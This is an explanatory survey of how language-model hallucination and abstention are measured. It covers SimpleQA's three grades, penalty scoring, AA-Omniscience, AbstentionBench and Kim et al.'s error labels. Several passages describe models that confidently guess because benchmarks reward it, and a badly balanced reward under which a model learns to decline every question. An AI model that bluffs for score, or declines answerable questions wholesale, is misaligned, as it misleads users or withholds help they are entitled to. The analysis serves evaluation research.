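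If base models are calibrated because they can predict their own answers, models that predict their answers better should be better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. On grade-school math, models and answer styles with more accurate predictions tended to be better calibrated.

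They don't expect good calibration on every kind of question. Their theory assumes that the test questions resemble the training data, and they give TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a likely exception.

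## Counting answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted

Semantic entropy and other confidence scores can help a developer decide when a model shouldn't answer. But a grader with only the labels "correct" and "incorrect" gives "I don't know" the same mark as a made-up answer, while adding a third label, "not attempted", separates the two.

### The three grades in SimpleQA

SimpleQA, an OpenAI test that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced, contains 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question has a single answer that shouldn't change over time, and two people had to arrive at it independently. A language model compares each response with the reference answer and assigns one of three grades:

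- Correct: the response contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- Incorrect: the response contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
- Not attempted: the response doesn't give the whole reference answer but doesn't contradict it either.

One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, so "Virgil van Dijk" counts as incorrect and "I don't know the answer to that question" counts as not attempted.

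Wei and colleagues wanted to test whether models "know what they know". An ideal model would get as many questions right as it could and decline the ones it wasn't confident about. These are some of their results from 2024:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
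| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o got about 9 more questions per hundred right than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also about 25 more wrong. The error rates are much higher than a user would see on everyday questions, because the question writers kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models had answered incorrectly.

The labels seem reliable. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader about two. They estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for example because a question has more than one right answer.

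The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that a model gets right and the share of its attempts that are right. For c correct answers, a attempts and n questions, it simplifies to 2c / (n + a). An extra guess adds 1 to the bottom of this fraction and, if it is right, 2 to the top. Guessing therefore raises the F-score on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, any guess with more than about an 18% chance of being right would have helped. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing and credit Adam Kalai, another OpenAI researcher, with pointing this out. SimpleQA Verified, which Google researchers released in 2025, is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions and also uses the F-score as its main measure.

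### Why guessing pays

Kalai and three coauthors made a broader argument about scoring in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p, while declining always scores 0, so guessing never lowers the expected score. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will get about three right and 997 wrong, and will score about three points more than a model that says "I don't know" every time.

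Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave only a little. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers end up favoring models that guess because they use such scores to choose between models and training methods.

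The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that leaderboards encourage developers to build models that guess is harder to test. Claude 3 Haiku declined 75% of the SimpleQA questions and GPT-4o declined 1%, although both companies faced the same leaderboards, so these incentives can't fully explain how often models guess. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

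### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. They compare writing with the simpler task of sorting plausible texts into valid ones and errors.

They imagine a test in which half the texts come from the training distribution, and are all valid, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It labels a text "valid" if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid texts, then

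error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and its training distribution give to the texts the model labels "valid".

The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of classification mistake. An error that the model labels "valid" makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Valid texts that the model labels "errors" each have a probability of 1/|E| or less in the model, so their combined probability is at most |V|/|E|. But the total probability of texts at or below this threshold differs by δ between the model and the training distribution, and any part of the model's total that isn't on valid texts is on errors.

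A version of the bound for questions uses the number of possible replies to each question. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the model gets 10% of its sorting decisions wrong and δ is 0.01, its error rate when writing replies is at least 0.20 − 2/364 − 0.01, or about 18%.

The proof assumes that the training text is free of errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real text to make things worse. The bound is useful only if δ is small. They argue that it usually is after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by rescaling some of its probabilities. A small δ is a kind of calibration, but it concerns how well the model matches its training text, and it doesn't mean that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.

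Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest when the facts follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate of hallucination, which they define as plausible falsehoods, is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once in the training data. If that share is 20%, a pretrained model should be wrong at least about 20% of the time.

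The bound is approximate because its exact form subtracts a term that shrinks slowly as the number of training examples grows. With a million examples, a share of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%, and with 100 million about 18%, in both cases before subtracting δ. Facts that appear once also don't explain every error. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

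None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and say "I don't know" to the rest. Its δ would be large because it would no longer imitate its training text, but this would matter little to users.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The repair that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for errors. Let a right answer score 1, "I don't know" score 0 and a wrong answer score −L. An answer with a probability p of being right has an expected score of

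p − (1 − p)L

Setting L = t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t. The expected score is then positive if p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

| Answer only if confidence is above | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above a confidence of two thirds. The 2026 version has the correct figure.

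Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea from school exams, and Wei and colleagues had already suggested them for SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model with 60% confidence in an answer can determine whether to give it. They want this done in the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests won't outweigh all the scores that reward guessing.

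They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models from 2025. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers are consistent, and declines to answer if they aren't. The next table shows the results when the questions didn't mention a penalty. The error and refusal rates are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point or so.

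| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard | Declined with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors for the first three models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

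With open rubrics, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. The result at a penalty of zero is less impressive than it sounds, because for that case the researchers changed the safeguard to pick the better of two answers and never decline. A hidden penalty of 1 would also have favored the safeguard for all four models, so an open rubric wasn't needed to get that result.

The open rubric helped the models decide when to answer. Without the safeguard, GPT-5's average score at a penalty of 1 was 0.05 when the penalty was hidden and 0.18 when the question stated it. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard even when the question stated the penalty, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

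### Objections to the penalty

Kalai and colleagues accept that real users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, and say that tests without a stated penalty are closer to everyday use. Their experiment can't rule out that a model could learn to avoid bluffing only when a prompt mentions points.

Although the choice of t may seem arbitrary, they argue that the grading is fair at any threshold as long as it is stated, and that one model can then be the best at every threshold. When the threshold is hidden, a cautious model scores better if wrong answers are penalized heavily, and a bold one scores better if they are penalized lightly.

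Web search won't make the problem disappear. Some facts aren't online, and when a search fails, a test with no penalty for wrong answers still rewards guessing.

A fixed penalty treats all mistakes alike, though a wrong guess about an elevator's capacity matters much more than one about an acronym. The preprint calls the labels correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", but argues that they are still better than only two labels.

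Developers could also use the three-way score as a training reward, though it is coarser than the proper scoring rules that Damani and colleagues used. But if each wrong answer loses 3 points, a model that is right 30% of the time loses an average of 1.8 points per answer. It may then learn to say "I don't know" to everything and get no further training on attempted answers. Tan and colleagues saw similar behavior when the reward was badly balanced. Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text isn't enough either, because the bound above already allows for such replies.

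### Three models on 100 questions

Even with three labels, a published result is often a single number, and the choice of number can change the ranking. Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Wrong | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Declined | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all that aren't correct | 100% | 33% | 100% |
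| Right minus wrong | −20 | 20 | 80 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −140 | −20 | 60 |

A and B have the same accuracy, although A makes three times as many mistakes. Among responses that aren't correct, A and C have the same share of wrong answers, although A makes six times as many mistakes as C. That share measures what a model does when it fails to get the right answer, but not how often it fails.

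Subtracting wrong answers from right ones puts the models in a sensible order, but it gives a mistake the same weight as a correct answer. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, B scores below 0, worse than a model that declines every question, because only two thirds of B's attempts are right. Readers can apply their own penalty if a paper publishes all three counts.

### AA-Omniscience and current models

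Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a larger test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. A second model then labels each response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With c, p, i and a as the numbers of these responses, in that order, the two main measures are

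Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index is the "right minus wrong" score from the example above, and the hallucination rate is the share on which A and C tie. A model that declined every question would score 0 on the index, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models in the original study.

Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. In the October 2026 results from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on the index at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The next table gives approximate counts for models with enough published figures to calculate them. The 2025 and 2026 rows use different sets of questions.

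| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 has a higher hallucination rate than Grok 4, although it gives far fewer wrong answers. It gets more questions right than any other model. Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon, it gives about 9 more right answers per hundred questions and 17 more wrong ones. Gemini is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

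Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Because Argon isn't among the top three on the index, it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly. In September, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, 1%, so a model can have a low rate without much knowledge.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led that September leaderboard, which used the old questions, with 44 points to Fable 5.1's 43. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra's hallucination rate at maximum effort was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was no lower.

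OpenAI's own figure for Astra is far lower. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that the company's launch post first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. The figure comes from an internal test, and two Stanford researchers told her that the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, gives barely any details about it, not even the number of questions. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs. Readers can't compare 4.2% with 51% unless they know what OpenAI counted and what it divided by.

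### What three labels still merge

Hedged and flat errors get the same label in SimpleQA. An answer that names Weghorst and adds, "I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure," counts as incorrect, just like a flat "Virgil van Dijk". (Kim and colleagues give errors with expressed uncertainty a class of their own.)

Studies label partial answers differently. Suppose the reference answer is "1 October 1998" and a model says "1998". By SimpleQA's definition this is not attempted, because it is incomplete but doesn't contradict the reference. *Cortex* (2026) grades SimpleQA with a different prompt, which counts incomplete answers as incorrect. Two papers can therefore report different SimpleQA error rates for identical answers. In AA-Omniscience the answer might count as partially correct, like "25" when the reference is 24.8. Wei and colleagues didn't always follow SimpleQA's definition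 themselves. When they had a person answer 1,000 of the questions as a check, they counted seven incomplete answers as incorrect.

A vague answer can also be useful. If someone asks for a birthday and the model correctly replies "sometime in autumn", the user has learned something. SimpleQA's definition classifies this reply as not attempted, the same as an outright refusal.

"Not attempted" also covers different reasons for not answering. The prompt in *Cortex* explicitly groups a model that doesn't know with one that refuses to answer. A model may decline to give a private person's birthday because of a privacy rule, or decline to quote a novel because of copyright, as some did in *ConfidenceBench*. Better search could help a model that lacks the fact, but it wouldn't change the behavior of one following a rule.

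The "not attempted" label doesn't show whether declining was a good decision. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested made Grok 4 withhold roughly 13 right answers and 32 wrong ones per hundred questions, and all 45 count as not attempted. Separating the right answers from the wrong ones requires an estimate of whether the model would have been right, such as P(IK) or the share of correct answers in repeated samples.

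### How well models abstain

Every question in SimpleQA has an answer, so whether a model should decline depends on how likely it is to answer correctly. Other questions have no good answer because they rest on a false premise or omit essential information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention, including some with unknown answers or outdated information, and tested 20 leading models of the time.

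Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, where this training usually helps. We would expect this if the training rewarded only right answers, but the result alone doesn't establish the cause.

A model can fail to abstain even when it has detected that a problem is unsolvable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models had internal information about whether a problem could be solved but often didn't use it to decline.

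These studies cover models from 2025 or earlier. The 2026 results on AA-Omniscience suggest that some developers have made real progress on factual questions. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, gave a wrong answer only about 5% of the time. But the benchmark's instructions are to decline when unsure, and every question has an answer, so a good score doesn't show that a model would notice a false premise in an ordinary conversation.

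## How Kim et al. sort errors by asking again

The label "incorrect" doesn't show whether a model could have given the right answer. Suppose a model names Vättern as Sweden's largest lake, but says "Vänern" when someone asks which Swedish lake has the greatest area. The model seems to have the fact, and a different prompt may elicit it. In a preprint from October 2026, Kim and colleagues ask a model the same question many times, in different forms, and sort its errors by the replies.

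### What researchers mean by the word

They began with an audit of 91 papers on text from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title.

| Definition of hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any factual error | 36 | 40% |
| Confident or plausible error | 32 | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a source | 19 | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

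Some of these assignments are debatable. The audit puts *HalluLens* under "any factual error", although *HalluLens* doesn't count a false answer as a hallucination if it agrees with the training data. Kim and colleagues also write that 77% of the papers treat uncertainty and hallucination alike or use one as a stand-in for the other. But that figure includes every paper that defines hallucination in terms of unfaithful or self-contradictory output, regardless of how it treats uncertainty. Only 11 papers on their list use uncertainty as a stand-in for hallucination.

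They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before telling them about the new scheme. Twenty-three said researchers should keep hallucination apart from uncertainty, and 4 said their own work did. According to the appendix, "uncertainty" means both the doubt a model expresses and the uncertainty a researcher estimates, so some of the 23 may not have meant that "I don't know" needs its own label. When asked which distinctions matter most, 19 chose the one between a model lacking a fact and misapplying a fact it has, which was the most common choice.

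### The labeling rule

Kim and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, and they call a response confident unless it openly expresses uncertainty. Their rule gives each question one label:

1. Ask the original question. If the answer is right, the label is "no hallucination".
2. If it isn't, ask again with other wordings, instructions and sampling settings that add no hints.
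3. If any reply is right, the label is "semantic illusion".
4. If no reply is right but at least one, including the first, expresses uncertainty, the label is "expressed uncertainty".
5. If every reply is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, the label is "confabulation".

Semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations, and expressed uncertainty doesn't. The label describes how one model handles a question, so another model may get a different label for the same question.

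The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. A model with a semantic illusion likewise has access to the fact but fails to use it, so a simple change to the prompt may help. A confabulation suggests that the model lacks the fact or can't access it, so it probably needs outside information or more training.

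The full test uses 30 paraphrases, five sampling settings and three instructions, such as "Return a concise answer only." A second version adds a fourth instruction that ends "If uncertain, say: I don't know." Running every combination produces 450 replies per question in the first version and 600 in the second.

### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation as a wrong answer that changes between samples, while Kim and colleagues define it as an error that no change of prompt corrects. The next table applies both definitions to a model whose first answer to the lake question is "Vättern".

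| All replies | Farquhar et al. | Kim et al. |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes Vättern, sometimes Vänern | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Always Vättern | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Vättern, Mälaren or Hjälmaren, never Vänern | Confabulation | Confabulation |

The two definitions classify the first two rows differently and the third the same way. Both groups associate the word with missing knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues expect a model without the fact to guess differently each time, while Kim and colleagues expect it to keep being wrong.

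Kim and colleagues don't cite the earlier paper, although Yarin Gal is an author of both. The earlier meaning is still in use. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for example, describes confabulated answers as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent.

The last two rows also differ in a way that is lost under the new label. A model that always says "Vättern" has a semantic entropy of 0, and one that spreads its answers evenly over three wrong lakes has a semantic entropy of 1.10. A detector based on disagreement can catch only the second model's errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separates the two cases by calling an error "self-consistent" only if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the greedy one. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, also distinguish an error that a model repeats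 from one that appears occasionally among many others. They found that a classifier could predict such error types from the model's activations.

### What the detectors caught

Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They used two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They gave the methods only the original question, not the paraphrases or the labels.

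The next table shows the share of errors with each label, based on ten paraphrases, and the average results for methods that use uncertainty. "Corrected" is the share of flagged errors that a method turned into right answers.

| | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty | Confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"I don't know" not invited** | | | |
| Share of errors | 62% | 2% | 36% |
| Hallucination score | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
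| Missed | 35.6% | 22.9% | 34.2% |
| Corrected | 29.5% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| **"I don't know" invited** | | | |
| Share of errors | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Hallucination score | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Missed | 35.9% | 30.8% | 50.4% |
| Corrected | 30.4% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty, which isn't hallucination by this definition. When models were invited to say "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations. But these averages come from only seven detectors, and they varied widely. The 50.4% has a standard deviation of 33.5 points, and the gap between 0.61 and 0.54 is much smaller than the usual spread of over 0.2. The difference in corrections is more convincing, since the standard deviations there are all below 9 points.

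Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected more confabulations than other methods did, but still only about 20%, a smaller share than they corrected of semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added information often isn't the fact the model lacks. They also report that signals from a model's activations work best for detecting confabulations, and stated doubt for detecting expressed uncertainty. These comparisons are suggestive at most, because each group contains only two to four methods and some methods belong to more than one group.

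One objection is that confabulations are hard to correct by definition, because the rule selects questions on which every prompt failed. Kim and colleagues reply that they used the extra prompts only for labeling, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't paraphrase. This answers only part of the objection, because a question that a model gets wrong hundreds of times is hard for that model, and any method that relies on the model's own knowledge will probably struggle with it.

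Asking again would also correct some semantic illusions. In the median case, Gemma answered 17% of the 30 paraphrases correctly and Llama answered 13%. A correction rate of 30% should therefore be compared with a baseline well above zero. The result for outside knowledge is better evidence that the labels separate different problems, because a method that supplies facts shouldn't depend so much on what the model has already learned.

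### What an invitation to say "I don't know" changes

Inviting "I don't know" cut confabulations from 36% of errors to 4%, but it didn't change the first answers. Without the invitation, a question counts as a confabulation only if every reply, including the first, is wrong and confident. If a single later "I don't know" moves that question to "expressed uncertainty", the first answer the user received is still a confident falsehood, which is what Kim and colleagues call a hallucination.

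This affects most of the group. The invitation can't move an error from "semantic illusion" to "expressed uncertainty", because the correct reply that put it in the first category is still there. If both halves of the table describe the same errors, at least 30 of the 32 percentage points under "expressed uncertainty" must have come from confabulations, so more than nine in ten of these questions had a confidently wrong first answer.

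It also changes what the detector scores mean. Suppose a detector flags the confident answer "Vättern". Without the invitation, the flag counts as catching a confabulation. If the model later answers "I don't know" to a prompt the detector never received, the same flag counts as a failure. The score of 0.57 for expressed uncertainty is therefore poor evidence that detectors mistake doubt for hallucination. The score of 0.61 avoids most of this problem, but it comes from only 2% of the errors.

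The rule can also make the reverse mistake. If a model first answers "I don't know" and later answers one paraphrase correctly, the rule labels the question a semantic illusion, and thus a hallucination, although the user never saw a false statement.

The label is still useful to a developer who can change the prompt, because it identifies questions on which the model's answer will express doubt if the prompt allows it. A developer could avoid both mistakes by separately recording whether the first answer was confident.

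The paper is also unclear about what counts as doubt. A footnote includes answers such as "I am not sure but maybe ...", but the formal definition in the appendix requires a refusal or a stated confidence of 0, so a wrong answer with 10% confidence would count as confident. Kim and colleagues found that wrong answers nearly always came with high confidence and refusals with confidence near zero, so the discrepancy probably affected few of their labels, though it would matter more for a model that used the whole confidence scale.

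### One right reply in thirty

A question that a model gets right on 1 of 30 paraphrases gets the same label as one that it gets right on 29. A developer could fix the error on the second question by taking the most common answer, but doing so would usually give a wrong answer to the first. The median shares above correspond to about five right replies in 30 for Gemma and four for Llama. For such questions, taking the most common answer would help only if the wrong replies were spread over many different answers.

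As with P(IK), some right replies may also be luck. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing correctly each time and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one hit in n tries is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 40% for 10 tries and 79% for 30. For a question about which ocean a trench lies in, a model that picks one of five oceans at random is almost certain to be right at least once in 30. The rule would then treat the fact as accessible. Replies from one model aren't fully independent, so the true chances are probably lower, but the full test also collects many replies to each paraphrase.

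Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases kept the question's meaning, gave no hints, and didn't make the right answer more probable on average. They acknowledge that the labels depend on the prompts tried. Extra prompts can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues call the confabulation rate an upper bound on the knowledge that prompting can't reach.

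Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30 (kappa of about 0.8). The labels were also largely stable when the sampling settings changed. Llama gave identically worded replies only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time, not corrected for chance. For everyday use, Kim and colleagues therefore recommend about ten paraphrases with greedy or low-temperature decoding, and a chart showing whether the labels have stabilized.

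These checks are sensible, but none of them rules out lucky guesses. Even a paraphrase with no hint gives the model another chance to guess. Stable labels don't rule out luck either, because a question that is easy to guess will reliably be labeled "semantic illusion". Kim and colleagues already calculate the share of right replies, and publishing this share would let readers set aside questions with only one or two right replies.

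### Not knowing and erring despite knowing

A stricter test for knowledge already existed. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated errors a model makes because it lacks a fact from errors it makes despite having it. Kim and colleagues don't cite this work either. Simhi and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, as follows:

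1. Ask each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5, after three solved examples.
2. If no answer is right, conclude that the model lacks the fact. If all six are right, conclude that it has the fact. Leave out everything in between.
3. Put the questions with six right answers to the model again, with a different introduction.
4. Label any wrong answer an error despite knowledge.

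The introductions included a plain request for accuracy, a message from an invented persona, a story with typos about two students taking a test, and a list of other questions with wrong answers. The models made errors on 4% to 24% of the questions they had answered correctly six times. The list of wrong answers caused the most errors, but even the request for accuracy caused errors on 4% to 12% of these questions. For example, Llama 3.1 8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

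Simhi and colleagues then added an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model, dataset and introduction, but only 1% to 3% of the errors from ignorance. The pattern resembles the later result for semantic illusions and confabulations. It is open to the same objection, because they had selected questions that the model could answer under a slightly different prompt.

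The labels were fairly stable. Across eight versions of the six-answer test, with changes such as a higher temperature or more samples, they agreed 92% to 94% of the time on average. Agreement fell to about 80% when the prompt had no solved examples.

The two schemes divide questions very differently, though they seem to make the same distinction. If a model has a 17% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, as Gemma does for its median semantic illusion, then in six independent tries it will get none right about 33% of the time and some but not all right about 67% of the time. It will almost never get all six right. Simhi and colleagues would therefore label a typical semantic illusion as ignorance or leave it out, rather than count it as an error despite knowledge, while Kim and colleagues treat the fact as accessible.

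The test used can change the apparent cause of most errors. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) report in *HACK* that Llama 3.1 8B got 66.0% of TriviaQA questions right in all six attempts, 3.4% in some and 30.6% in none. By that test, ignorance accounts for 90% of the questions the model didn't always get right. In the 2026 preprint, confabulations make up only 36% of errors. The experiments used different questions, but much of the difference probably comes from the number and variety of attempts, since one right reply is enough to classify an error as a semantic illusion.

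*HACK* also splits the errors in the earlier division by certainty, which gives four types. It measures certainty with a numerical score, not by whether the answer contains a phrase such as "I'm not sure". A wrong answer can therefore count as uncertain in *HACK* but confident under Kim and colleagues' rule.

Simhi and colleagues checked the knowledge labels with steering, which changes a model's activations while it answers. They added a multiple of the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers. Steering supplies no facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors labeled as made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of those labeled as made from ignorance. The difference in rates supports the distinction, although the corrections in the ignorance group suggest that some of those labels were wrong.

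### Facts that never reach the answer

Even a thousand wrong answers don't prove that a model lacks a fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, sampling 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about subjects such as spouses, authors and record labels. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations whether an answer was right. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it in any of the 1,000 samples. They used only one wording per question, so a paraphrase might have led a model to produce some of these answers.

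Kim and colleagues allow for this by describing the knowledge behind a confabulation as absent or inaccessible. But the remedies differ, since a search engine can supply an absent fact, while an inaccessible one may need a better way to extract it from the model. In their experiments, methods that work on a model's internal states corrected a few confabulations. Kim and colleagues leave open whether such methods can recover facts that prompting can't. One of these methods, NoVo, chooses from a list of candidate answers, so its successes may come from the list.

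The preprint is also very new, and it compares detectors on only two small models answering short factual questions. Its check on the number of paraphrases included a few other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Larger models that more often decline to answer could produce a very different mix of labels, especially when the prompt invites them to say "I don't know".

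## The same answers under every scheme

Researchers designed the eight schemes for different tests, so published results rarely show how two of them would label the same answer. An invented example makes the comparison easier. Suppose five models answer the question "In what year did the US drug regulator approve the first Ebola vaccine?" The right answer is 2019. (The vaccine was Merck's Ervebo, and the approval came that December.)

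Each model answers once, states its confidence, and then answers the same question another 30 times. All the replies and numbers are invented, and the schemes need a few more assumptions:

- The grader looks only for the year.
- Rewording the question produces the same mix of replies as repeating it.
- Each model gets 40% of questions about drug approvals right.
- For Ji and colleagues' scheme, the grader also has an article that gives the year of approval but not the month or the maker.

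| | "2019" | "2021" | "Probably 2021, but I am not sure" | "I don't know" | "December 2019, made by Pfizer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 95% | 95% | 45% | 0% | 95% |
| Correct samples out of 30 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 30 |
| Other samples | 6 say 2021 | 30 say 2021 | 18 say 2021 | 30 refusals | None |
| **Guo et al.**, ten bins | 90–100% | 90–100% | 40–50% | 0–10% | 90–100% |
| **Kadavath et al.**, training label for P(IK) | Mostly "I know" | "I don't know" | Mostly "I don't know" | "I don't know" | "I know" |
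| **Lin et al.**, training label | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| **Xiong et al.**, consistency | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Ji and colleagues** | No hallucination | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | No hallucination | Extrinsic |
| **Semantic entropy** | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| **Three-way count** | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct |
| **Kim and colleagues** | No hallucination | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty | No hallucination |

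P(True) is missing because it requires the model's token probabilities.

### Which replies end up together

Lin and colleagues assign one training label to each group of questions, so all five replies get the same label. The confidence bins put the unhedged "2021" in the same bin as the two replies that give the right year. Consistency and semantic entropy can't distinguish a model that always says "2021" from one that always refuses, or from one that always gives the right year but the wrong company.

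The three-way count separates the refusal from the errors but does not record the hedge in "Probably 2021". Kim and colleagues' labels give the best result in the table, since they merge only the two replies with the right year. But that result depends on the samples, because if the hedging model had never said "2019", it would have received the same label as the model that refused, "expressed uncertainty".

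Only Ji and colleagues' scheme flags Pfizer, the false maker. The other schemes here miss it because they rely either on a grader that checks for the year or on samples that all repeat the mistake. But Ji and colleagues' scheme gives the correct month the same label as Pfizer, "extrinsic", because the article mentions neither.

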